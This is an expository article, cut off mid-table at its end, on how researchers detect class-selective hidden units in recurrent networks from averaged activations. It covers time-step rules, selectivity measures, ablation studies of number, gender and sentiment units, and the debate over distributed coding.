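# Identifying class-selective hidden units in recurrent networks from averaged activations

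## How a hidden unit's average activation for each class is computed

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one element at a time. At each step it passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next step. The hidden state is the network's only record of the earlier elements, and each number in it is the activation of one hidden unit. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its outputs but doesn't label the units, so researchers have to test whether a particular unit has something to do with, say, positive as opposed to negative film reviews. A common first step is to run many labelled reviews through the network, average the unit's activation over the reviews in each class, and compare the averages.

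Researchers disagree about what a gap between a unit's class averages means. Some think strongly selective units carry out the network's computation. Others think the network spreads its computation over many units, none of which has to stand out, and still others argue that which units look selective depends largely on the measure of selectivity. All of them start from the same kind of recording, and their results depend a good deal on how they reduce it to one number per class.

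### What there is to record

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, write the update of a simple recurrent network as

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, and $b$ is a list of constants. The tanh function maps each sum to a value between −1 and 1. *DeepBase* (2018) defines a hidden unit as a single dimension of $h_t$.

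A network with one unit shows how the memory works. Let the input weight be 1, the recurrent weight 0.5 and the constant 0, and let the input be 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. The unit's activation is then 0.76, 0.36, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.04 over the first five steps, so the effect of the input fades gradually after the input itself has stopped. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) studies larger networks built on much the same plan, with 256 hidden units, which run for 50 time steps on one of its tasks. Each unit keeps 80 per cent of its previous value at every step, and random noise is added to the update during training.

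The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has a second vector alongside the hidden state. This is the cell state $c_t$, and its job is to hold information for longer:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates with entries between 0 and 1, which the network computes at each step from the input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell value is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of a new candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell value passes to the hidden state. A related design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), also has gates but uses only one state vector, $h_t$.

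An LSTM therefore has two values for each unit at each step, and researchers differ in which one they record. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, coloured text according to the tanh of the cell state. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, also chose the cell state for LSTMs, reasoning that it maintains the long-term memory, though their method also works on $h_t$. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) calls $h$ the "fast" state and $c$ the "slow" state.

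Whether a class difference appears at all can depend on whether $h_t$ or $c_t$ is averaged. Suppose a cell holds 1.5 for one class and −1.5 for the other, but its output gate is at 0.05 because the information is not needed yet. The hidden state is then roughly 0.045 for one class and −0.045 for the other. At that step, averages of $h_t$ would show almost no difference between the classes, while averages of $c_t$ would show a large one. Both are valid, because the cell state is what the unit is storing and the hidden state is what the rest of the network can read from it at that moment.

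### From a recording to a class mean

The researcher first freezes the weights and then runs labelled sequences through the network, preferably ones not used in training. At every time step, the researcher records the chosen vector in an array indexed by sequence, time step and unit. For 400 sequences of 50 steps and a network of 256 units, this array holds about five million numbers.

Next comes a rule for time. Each sequence has left a whole series of activations for each unit, and the rule turns the series into one value. Four rules are common: take the activation at the final step, take the mean over all steps, take the maximum, or take the activation at a step that lines up with some event, such as the arrival of a particular word. Write $s_{n,i}$ for the value that the rule gives for unit $i$ in sequence $n$. The class mean of the unit for class $A$, with $N_A$ sequences, is then

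$$\mu_{i,A} = \frac{1}{N_A} \sum_{n \in A} s_{n,i}$$

The rule for handling time steps affects the result more than the last formula does. For example, suppose all sequences last 50 steps and a unit's activation is normally 0.10. Every class A sequence contains one word, somewhere in the middle, that raises the activation to 0.90 for a single step before it returns to 0.10. Class B sequences contain no such word.

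| Rule for time | Class mean, A | Class mean, B | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mean over steps | 0.116 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Step of the word (same position in B) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Although the unit detects its word perfectly, averaging shrinks the response to a fiftieth of its size, and the final-step rule removes it entirely. If the idling level also varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap of 0.016 is about a third of a standard deviation, while the gap of 0.80 is sixteen standard deviations. In a longer text, such as a film review of 240 words, the same response would move the mean by only about 0.003.

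The maximum also tends to rise with sequence length, which the table does not show. Suppose a unit responds to nothing and its activation varies independently at each step around 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 50 such values averages about 0.21, and the largest of 200 averages about 0.24. If one class has longer sequences, its average maximum will therefore be higher even though the unit does not distinguish between the classes.

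There is a good argument for using only the activation at the final step in networks that classify a sequence once, at the end, even though this looks like the crudest rule. The output layer of such a network receives only the final hidden state, so a response that has faded by then can have affected the classification only through its earlier effects on other units. The argument does not apply to networks that produce an output at every step.

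Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) provide some experimental evidence on how much each rule preserves in *Why and when should you pool?*. They trained LSTMs that read each text in both directions, with 256 hidden units, to classify long texts. They built the rule for time into the network, so the classifier received only the end states, the mean over steps or the maximum. At test time they attached random Wikipedia sentences to film reviews. Accuracy fell sharply for the end-state and mean versions but much less for the maximum. The end-state version lost the most accuracy when the irrelevant text was on both sides of the review, which fits their other finding that such networks rely on the words at the two ends of a text. Maini and colleagues speculate that the mean keeps the network from picking out the important words because it gives every step equal weight. The direction of the effect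 is as expected from the arithmetic above. However, the experiment bears on class means only by analogy, because these networks adapted to the rule during training, whereas a researcher computing class means applies it to a finished network.

Aligning to an event avoids the dilution if the researcher knows which event to choose. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, made this easy by generating their own sentences. One of their sets follows the pattern "the boy near the car greets the guy", so the subject is always the second word and the verb always the sixth. This let them average a unit's cell state and gates at each word over the 600 sentences of a condition (singular subject with singular second noun, singular with plural, and so on) and plot the averages with their standard deviations. *Primate-like perceptual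 decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) studies LSTM agents of 128 units that judge the direction of moving dots, and aligns the unit traces with either the onset of the stimulus or the agent's response. It measures selectivity as the change in a unit's activity between stimulus onset and the first full step of motion, which removes the unit's prior activity level.

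Ming and colleagues also average changes in activation instead of the activations themselves. For each word, they compute $h_t - h_{t-1}$ (or the same difference in the cell state) at every occurrence and average the results. Because the hidden state carries over from step to step, a unit's activation at a word partly reflects earlier input. Subtracting the previous state gives a value closer to the effect of the word itself.

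Activations can also be averaged separately at each time step. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) does this for a state-space model, a type of network that, like a recurrent network, updates a hidden state step by step. Averaging each unit's activation over 1,000 episodes at every step of a delay gives a curve for that unit. Some curves rise or fall steadily, and others peak at one moment. A single mean over the whole delay would be the same for a steady rise as for a constant activation at the midpoint of that rise.

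Padding and the order of averaging can both cause avoidable errors. Software usually processes sequences in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros to a common length, so the "final step" must be the last real step, and the mean must exclude the padding. The order of averaging matters when sequences differ in length. Suppose one sequence has 10 steps with a mean activation of 0.8 and another has 90 steps with a mean of 0.2. Averaging within each sequence first and then across sequences gives 0.5, while pooling all 100 steps gives 0.26 because the longer sequence counts nine times as much.

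### Where the averages come from, and an alternative to them

An early example of averaging a recurrent network's hidden activations comes from Elman (1990), *Finding Structure in Time*. Elman trained a simple recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of 27,354 words, made up of 10,000 short program-generated sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word had its own bit in the input, so the input vectors did not encode grammar or meaning. After six passes through the stream, Elman froze the weights, ran the stream through once more, and saved the hidden state at every word. He then averaged all the hidden states for each word, regardless of context, which reduced the 27,354 vectors to 29.

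A clustering program, which joins the most similar vectors first and then joins similar groups, arranged the 29 averages into a tree. The tree reflected categories that the network had learned from word order. It separated verbs from nouns, then divided the nouns into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns split into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns into groups that included foods and breakable things.

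Elman compared whole vectors of averaged activations and was sceptical about interpreting single units. He argued that each unit helps represent many concepts, and that its activation may mean nothing in isolation. Later researchers adopted his averaging but not this reservation, and compared the class averages for each unit separately.

Averaging hidden states in a recurrent network can make words of the same category look similar even if the network has learned nothing, as Elman notes in a footnote crediting Tony Plate. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding inputs, and words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their averages come out alike. Elman therefore also clustered all the individual hidden states. He found the same tree, with each word branching further into its separate occurrences and no occurrence in another word's branch. This supports his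 tree, but the problem applies to every class mean, including those of single units. If two classes of sentences differ in their typical word order or vocabulary, even a unit with random weights can have a different average activation for each class. The size of that difference can be measured with an untrained control, by running the same analysis on a network of the same architecture with its random initial weights.

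Clustering the individual states also revealed a grouping by sentence position that the averages had hidden. Occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence lay close together, as did those at the end, and occurrences of "girl" were grouped in the same way. A class mean does not preserve this structure, which remains only in the spread of activations around the mean, so the spread is worth reporting along with the mean.

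Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, started with individual units instead of classes. Their network had two GRU pathways that read image captions, one predicting features of the image and the other predicting the next word. They stored the hidden state at every step of every caption in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each time step, then sorted each row to find the contexts with the highest activations. For one unit in the image pathway, these contexts were full of references to laptops, cables and cords. A unit in the word-prediction pathway was most active for a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving".

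A list of the inputs that activate a unit most needs no predefined classes, so it can reveal a category that nobody thought to test. It relies on the assumption, stated by Kádár and colleagues, that high activation indicates importance, and it shows only the unit's most extreme responses. For example, a unit might rise from 0.10 to 0.90 for one in ten sequences of class A and stay at 0.10 for all other sequences. If class A had 200 sequences, the unit's top twenty would all come from that class, making it look like a pure detector. Its class means, 0.18 for class A and 0.10 for the other class, would reveal that it does not respond to nine tenths of class A. A list of highest activations would also miss a unit that responds strongly by going negative.

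### Four measures of the gap

The simplest measure is the mean difference, $\mu_A - \mu_B$, on the unit's own activation scale. This difference is easy to interpret but hard to compare across units. Hidden-state activations stay between −1 and 1, while cell states can go outside that range, so a difference of 0.1 may be large for one unit and small for another.

The standardised difference, $d$, divides the gap by the spread within the classes:

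$$d = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{2}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations within each class and the classes are of equal size. A $d$ of 1 means that the class means lie one standard deviation apart. Neuroscientists use the closely related quantity $d'$ for living cells, as in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026), which includes a $d'$ for each unit in recordings from two monkeys.

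The AUC (area under the curve) expresses the same comparison as a probability. It is the chance that the unit is more active for a randomly drawn sequence from class A than for one from the other class.

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_A > s_B) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_A = s_B)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the unit's values on the two sequences. With 200 sequences in each class, one can count through all 40,000 pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Below 0.5, the unit's values tend to be higher for class B, so an AUC of 0.39 separates the classes as well as 0.61. If the activations in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, $\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two independent draws has $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of a single draw. AUC depends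 only on the order of the values, so at a single step it is the same for a cell state as for its tanh, although the means and $d$ change. Lakretz and colleagues used AUC to score how well a single unit's cell activity predicts whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

The class selectivity index compares the highest class mean with the average of all the others:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

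For activations that are never negative, the index runs from 0, when all class means are equal, to 1, when the unit is active for only one class. It comes from work on feedforward image networks, which process an image in one pass and carry no hidden state. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) discusses it under the name class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS). In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024), the calculation first averages a unit's activation over all positions in an image, then over all images of a class. In a recurrent network, the rule for handling time steps replaces the average over positions. The same formula applies in principle, but tanh units can have negative class means, which make the ratio meaningless.

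*Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) uses a variant of the selectivity score that divides the difference between a unit's highest and lowest class means by the highest. It sets the score to zero for units whose highest mean is close to zero. Different formulas give the same unit different scores, so a selectivity score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

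### A unit with a small gap

For example, a trained recurrent network might process 200 sequences from each of two classes, A and B. A fixed rule reduces a hidden unit's activations over time to one value per sequence. For one unit, these values might average 0.52 for class A and 0.48 for class B, with a standard deviation of 0.10 within each class and roughly bell-shaped distributions.

The mean difference is 0.04. Dividing it by the standard deviation of 0.10 gives $d = 0.4$. The AUC is $\Phi(0.4/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.61, so in a random pair of sequences, one from each class, the unit's activation is higher for the class A sequence about six times out of ten. The class selectivity index divides the difference by the sum of the two means, 1.00, which gives 0.04. The variant that divides by the highest mean gives about 0.08. Since the index has a maximum of 1, a value of 0.04 suggests almost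 no selectivity, while $d$ and AUC show a modest difference between the classes. If the standard deviation had been 0.01, $d$ would have been 4 and the AUC above 0.99, but the index would still have been 0.04.

The unit is a poor classifier of individual sequences. A threshold of 0.50 would sort about 58 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A list of the twenty sequences that activate it most strongly, in the style of Kádár and colleagues, would contain about fourteen from class A and six from class B. On that evidence, the unit would look slightly selective for class A, but not enough to be called a detector.

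A trained network gives exactly the same activations every time it reads the same sequence, unless someone injects noise, so the spread of 0.10 comes from differences among the sequences in words, length and many other features besides class. A different set of 400 sequences would give somewhat different class means, and a gap between the means could arise from the choice of sequences alone. A statistical test can assess whether 0.04 is too large a gap to explain this way.

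Even if a unit's gap passes the test, the network may not use the unit. The unit could track something that tends to accompany class A, while the output layer gives its activation no weight. It could also be one of a hundred weak contributors whose sum the network relies on. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) observes that most units in recurrent networks have no clear interpretation, and cautions that focusing on the few that do may mislead. Units with a $d$ of 0.4 belong to that unclear majority, and the gap alone doesn't show whether the network uses them or the difference is noise.

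## The case that selective units do the network's work

Some researchers think that the units that stand out for a class are the ones a network uses to process it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his co-workers at the University of Bristol have argued this for recurrent networks. They are arguing against parallel distributed processing, in which a network represents each thing as a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Bowers accepts that networks often work that way, but he claims that a distributed code fails under certain demands and that training then produces localist units. A localist unit responds to one thing, such as a word or a letter, and its activations for that thing do not overlap with its activations for anything else.

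### Holding several words at once

This argument depends mostly on the need to hold several items in short-term memory at once. Suppose a network has four hidden units and codes "cot" as 1100, "ban" as 0011, "gus" as 1010 and "bop" as 0101. If it stores two words by adding their patterns, "cot" and "ban" give 1111, but so do "gus" and "bop", so the hidden state doesn't show which pair the network read. This problem, in which a network may be unable to separate distributed patterns once they blend, is called the superposition catastrophe. It arises only when a network stores more than one word at a time. With one unit per word (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001), the first pair gives 1100 and the second gives 0011, which removes the ambiguity.

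Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, tested whether training leads a network to the second kind of code. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, describes the set-up in detail. A simple recurrent network with 200 hidden units read a list of three-letter words, one per step. After the last word it had to switch on the output units for all the words in the list, in any order. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. The researchers trained some networks on a vocabulary of 30 words and others on 300, with lists of one, three, five or seven words. A vocabulary of 30 allows about two million sets of seven words and a vocabulary of 300 about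 40 trillion, so the larger one gives far more chances for two blends to look alike.

To see what the units had learned, the researchers presented single words to the trained networks and drew a jitterplot for each hidden unit. Each point in a jitterplot represents one word. Its horizontal position is the unit's activation for that word, and its vertical position is arbitrary and only keeps the points from overlapping. The points for a distributed unit spread along the horizontal axis with no visible order. For a localist unit, one word or group of words sits apart from the rest. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) reproduces the plot of a unit that responded selectively to "cot".

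The researchers also gave each unit a score. For a letter $L$ and a unit with activation $a(w)$ for word $w$, it is

$$\text{selectivity} = \min_{w \ni L} a(w) \; - \max_{w \not\ni L} a(w)$$

or the lowest activation among words that contain the letter minus the highest among words that do not. Any score above 0 means that the two groups do not overlap, so the AUC is 1. The unit with the small gap from the earlier example would score around −0.5. The 2014 study called a unit localist only if it scored above 0.5. This is a severe test, and a later search of AlexNet, a feedforward image network, found no localist units at all.

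In the recurrent networks such units did appear, and their number rose with list length. With the 300-word vocabulary, networks trained on single words had no letter units, those trained on lists of three had six on average, and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28. With 30 words, the units coded whole words instead, and in the hardest version of the task an average of 21 of the 30 words had their own unit. One weakness is that the networks trained on lists of seven from the larger vocabulary recalled only about 20 per cent of the lists correctly, so some of the most selective networks performed the task poorly.

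In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) examined what localist units are useful for. They again used 200 hidden units and vocabularies of 30 and 300 words, but the network now had to recall up to nine words in order, spelling each one out over 30 letter units. They also tested it on words that were not in its training data.

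| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Letters with a unit scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 30 | Almost none | 0 of 30 |
| Lists | 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 of 30 |
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 of 30 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 of 30 |

Only one of the four conditions produced localist units, and five repetitions gave the same pattern. Bowers and colleagues explain the first row by a bias towards familiar words. With 30 words, the network can resolve an ambiguous blend by choosing the most likely familiar list, which works until a list contains a new word. With 300 words, too many familiar lists fit the same blend for this to work, so the network learns separate units for letters. These units also work for new words, which use the same letters.

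Harder tasks need more training, and long training alone could have made units selective. To check, the researchers again trained networks on single words but cut the hidden layer from 200 units to as few as 10. The smallest network needed ten million trials, yet none of the reduced networks developed a unit scoring above 0.5. The researchers also rebuilt three earlier memory models. They found letter units in the two that could recall new syllables, but none in the one that failed on new letters.

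The first row of the table complicates the wider argument, though. A network can recall lists of familiar words without any localist units, so the superposition catastrophe doesn't always force a network to develop them.

### Removing the letter units

A selective unit might still contribute nothing to recall. To test this, Bowers and colleagues took the network trained on lists from the larger vocabulary and removed, one at a time, each of the 33 units that scored above 0.1 in either direction. After each removal they tested recall of all 1,000 words, presented singly. Of the 33 units, 29 were more active for words with their letter than for any word without it. Removing one of these 29 made recall fail for an average of 25 per cent of words with the letter and close to 0 per cent of words without it, which is a large and specific effect for one unit among 200.

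The effects of removing individual units varied widely around the average. One of the two units for the letter "i" scored 0.42, and removing it made the network fail on every word with an "i". The other scored 0.99, the highest in the network, and removing it had no effect. In all, eight of the 29 removals had no effect. When the published results are grouped by score, removing a unit that scored 0.5 or more made 16 per cent of its words fail on average (14 units), compared with 33 per cent for the less selective units (15 units). Within this network, a unit's preferred letter predicted which words would fail, but a higher score did not predict more failures.

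Bowers and colleagues point to redundancy, because a network with two units for "i" can lose one. They add that no biologically plausible theory of localist coding expects the loss of a single neuron to wipe out a word. Redundancy can't be the whole answer, because the network could also lose its only unit for "x". They conclude that it probably had a distributed code for "x" as well. The other four units were less active for their letter than for all other words. Removing two of these made the network fail on 97 per cent or more of the words *without* the letter, so these two units seem to have helped code for nearly everything else.

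Martin, a researcher at the same university, could not replicate the 2014 result, which weakens the claim that memory load produces localist units. Networks with the original settings did not learn to recall lists of seven from the 300-word vocabulary. He changed the training method and the starting values of the hidden state, and recorded the units at every position in the list instead of only for single words. No unit was as selective as those originally reported, and list length had no effect on selectivity. Martin could not explain the discrepancy, but he found that large random starting weights, like those of the original study, give a network more selective units before any training. However, if all four conditions in the follow-up started from weights of the same size, starting weights alone would not explain why only one condition produced letter units.

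### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the best-known selective unit in a recurrent network without looking for one. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 hidden units to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews that had no sentiment labels.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers ran labelled texts through it, took the final cell state of every unit, and trained a simple classifier on a weighted sum of these values. The classifier had an L1 penalty, which pushes a unit's weight to zero unless the unit improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that they noticed how few units the classifier used, and on closer inspection found one that was highly predictive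 of sentiment by itself.

For IMDB film reviews, a histogram of the unit's final values had two separate humps, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains.

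Comparing class averages would easily have identified this unit. If its values in each class were roughly normal with equal spread, an accuracy of 92.3 per cent would correspond to a $d$ of about 2.9 and an AUC of about 0.98, compared with a $d$ of 0.4 and an AUC of 0.61 for the unit with the small gap. The unit still isn't strictly localist, because nearly 8 per cent of reviews fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

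The accuracy figures show what an outside classifier can read from the unit, while the evidence that the network itself uses the unit comes from generated text. Radford and colleagues had the network write new reviews while they held the unit at 1 or at −1 at every step. The reviews were mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1. The negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. They published random samples but did not report how often the sentiment came out as intended. The samples show that the unit can influence the output, but not that sentiment depends on it alone. A later re-analysis by Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing the unit reduced accuracy only slightly.

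Radford and colleagues suggest that the gates of an LSTM may help explain why a network would put sentiment into one unit when a combination of many would work as well. Gates multiply the state entry by entry, so a network that has to keep or erase one piece of information separately can do so most directly if that information has its own entry. Radford and colleagues did not test this explanation.

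### Number units in an English language model

Lakretz and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for the view. They took an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 hidden units, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word, and tested it on subject-verb agreement. After "the boys near the car", the network should give a higher probability to "greet" than to "greets", even though the nearest noun is singular. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form the higher probability.

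Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, stood out. The figures below are percentages of correct choices, and "little change" means a loss of less than 10 per cent.

| Sentence | All units intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet … | 92.0 | 48.0 | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets … | 87.2 | Little change | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet … | 99.2 | 63.7 | Little change |
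| The boy near the cars kindly greets … | 91.2 | Little change | 54.0 |
| The boy greets … / The boys greet … | 100 | Little change | Little change |

Chance is 50 per cent, so removing one unit out of 1,300 reduces the network almost to guessing in several of these conditions. No other unit had this effect consistently. The damage also depends on the subject's number, since unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. On ordinary sentences from a corpus, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent. Removing unit 988 made little difference on those sentences, and its effect became clear only on the constructed ones.

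Lakretz and colleagues only then averaged the units' gate and cell-state values over each condition. The averages fit a memory for grammatical number. When a singular subject appears, the singular unit's input gate opens and its cell state becomes strongly negative. Between subject and verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate closes, so the second noun does not overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens just before the verb. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. Comparing class means would have revealed what these units do, but searching for the inputs that activate them most would have missed it, because both units store number as a negative value.

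The readout weights from each number unit fall into two separate ranges, one for singular verb forms and one for plural forms. Their signs are such that the unit's negative stored value raises the probability of the correct form. Two arbitrarily chosen units showed no such separation.

Lakretz and colleagues then asked what controls the number units' gates. They trained a regression to predict, from the hidden state, how deeply nested each word is in its sentence, and picked out the units with unusually large weights. Removing these units together harmed agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size did, though in one condition the result narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.052$). One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and drops immediately afterwards. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language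 Models and Humans* (2020) again reports that its activation follows the main subject-verb dependency across various constructions. Compared with all the other weights into the number units' gates, those from unit 1150 are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the mean for the two forget gates, and 16 and 7 below it for the input gates. Unit 1150 therefore pushes the number units to keep their stored values while it is active.

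Lakretz and colleagues identify the units that store the information, the unit that controls the storage, and the weights through which the result reaches the output. Their ablations support most of this account, so the evidence goes beyond a correlation between activity and class. They also report that the key findings held when they trained the same model from other random starting points and with other settings.

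However, the network also uses units other than the two number units to track number. Removing any single unit does not impair its accuracy on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units in the second layer with similarly divided readout weights. These follow the number of the last noun. While the subject is being read, each predicts its number with an AUC above 0.9, but the unit's value switches when a noun of the other number appears. Removing all ten together lowered accuracy on the short sentences, compared with removing random groups of ten (1,000 groups were tested). In this network, then, single units carry number over long distances, while a group of units carries it over short ones.

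### Gender units in eight French models

A result from a single network might be a fluke, so it helps to have results from several. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia from different random starting points. Each had 1,300 hidden units in two layers, and in three of the eight, the input and output layers shared their weights. The paper tested grammatical gender, which French speakers mostly have to learn noun by noun because a noun's meaning doesn't indicate it. After "la robe" (the dress, feminine), the network should assign a higher probability to "est bleue" than to "est bleu", and to "est tombée" (fell) than to "est tombé". Harder versions put up to eleven words between the noun and the adjective or participle, or added a second noun of the other gender, as in "la robe avec le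 sac" (the dress with the bag).

The researchers again removed units one at a time. In every model, removing any one of a few units severely harmed performance, which dropped by more than 40 per cent in some constructions with an interfering noun. Sukumaran and colleagues give the number of such units as one to five per model in their abstract, two or three in their results, and one to three in their list by model. All of these counts are a tiny fraction of the 1,300 units. In the model they describe most fully, unit 870 mattered for gender in plural nouns, unit 1098 for gender more generally, and unit 958 for long or interrupted sentences whatever the gender. The same units mattered for adjectives and participles. Later recordings of activity showed the gender units switching on at the noun and holding their value until the word that had to agree.

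The researchers called a unit critical if accuracy after its removal was more than three standard deviations below the mean for all removals (a z-score below −3). In a normal distribution, 0.135 per cent of values lie that low, or about 1.8 units out of 1,300. So if every unit mattered slightly and the effects were normally distributed, the criterion would still pick out about two units in each condition, which is close to the number the study reports. The count alone is therefore not evidence that a few units matter much more than the rest.

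The argument rests mainly on the size of the drops in accuracy. If removing an ordinary unit changes accuracy by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, removing a unit that only just met the criterion would lower accuracy by a point or two. A unit whose removal lowered accuracy by 40 points would lie about 33 standard deviations below the mean, even after allowing for how much that unit itself widens the spread. A normal distribution of small effects would not produce such a value. The recurrence of the same few units across many constructions also supports the argument, since chance would tend to mark different units each time.

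Feminine agreement deteriorated far more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues explain this with an idea from earlier work on default reasoning. They propose that the network treats masculine as the default, encoded across its weights, and needs an active signal only for feminine nouns. Comparing a unit's mean activations for feminine and masculine nouns can't show that only one class depends on the unit, because the gap between the means is the same whichever class one starts from.

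### From important units to selective ones

Both agreement studies found their main units by removing them, and looked at the units' activity afterwards. A search by averages instead starts with units whose class means differ, which the network may not use. The agreement studies show that the activity of some units an LSTM depends on heavily also differs strongly between classes, but they don't show that the network depends on most units with a strong difference.

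In the English model, a search by averages at the subject noun would have returned ten short-range units and two long-range ones, since all of them separate singular from plural well. Only two of the twelve are critical on their own. Averaging just before the verb would separate the groups, but only if the second noun matched the subject in number in half of the sentences. The short-range units follow the number of the second noun by that point, so their mean difference between singular and plural subjects would shrink towards zero. If the two nouns usually agreed in number, the short-range units would still appear to track the subject.

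Among these studies, only the one that removed letter units from the memory network started with selective units and tested whether the network needed each one, and it found that the most selective unit was dispensable. The view is well supported for a few units that carry one feature across a long gap, in networks where researchers have removed them and seen the output fail. Those units all separate their classes strongly, so this evidence gives no reason to expect that a network would fail without a unit whose $d$ is 0.4.

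## The case that the work is spread over many units

A unit's average activation can differ between classes even when the unit contributes little to the network's output. Suppose a network with 256 hidden units stores the sentiment of a review as a pattern over all of them. A positive review slightly raises some activations and lowers others, and the output layer adds up the changes. Every unit's mean activation then differs between positive and negative reviews. Any ranking by that difference will put one unit at the top, but that unit may supply only a small part of the sum.

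On this view, a distributed code would produce class differences in single units, so such a difference is not evidence of a specialised unit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between the information an observer can decode from a network and the information the network's later computations use. They cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task details remained decodable from the population after researchers excluded the individually selective neurons. They also cite an experiment in which changing interpretable units changed a network's behaviour, and they don't conclude that single units never matter. They advise treating the single unit as a hypothesis about where the explanation lies.

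Two studies of language models show that removing a single unit can have almost no effect, though the units they tested were in feed-forward layers, not recurrent networks. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one unit from a model with 250,880 of them changed its prediction error by a median of 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 change caused by a disturbance the size of a rounding error. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that separates function words such as "the" from content words. The model relied heavily on this distinction but very little on that unit. Removing the unit's output made almost no difference to the next-word predictions, but removing the whole direction that separates the two kinds of word, and so the contribution of every unit that carries it, did 148 times as much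 damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

### The sentiment neuron under re-analysis

The most direct challenge to the importance of a selective unit in recurrent networks concerns the sentiment neuron. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) used the method of Radford and colleagues to train a classifier to predict sentiment from the recorded final cell states of their LSTM. They trained the classifier on 70 per cent of the reviews, tuned it on 10 per cent and tested it on 20 per cent. They compared three versions, which used all the units, all except the sentiment neuron, and the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that each version classified correctly.

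| Reviews | All units | Without the neuron | Neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| MR (short film reviews) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
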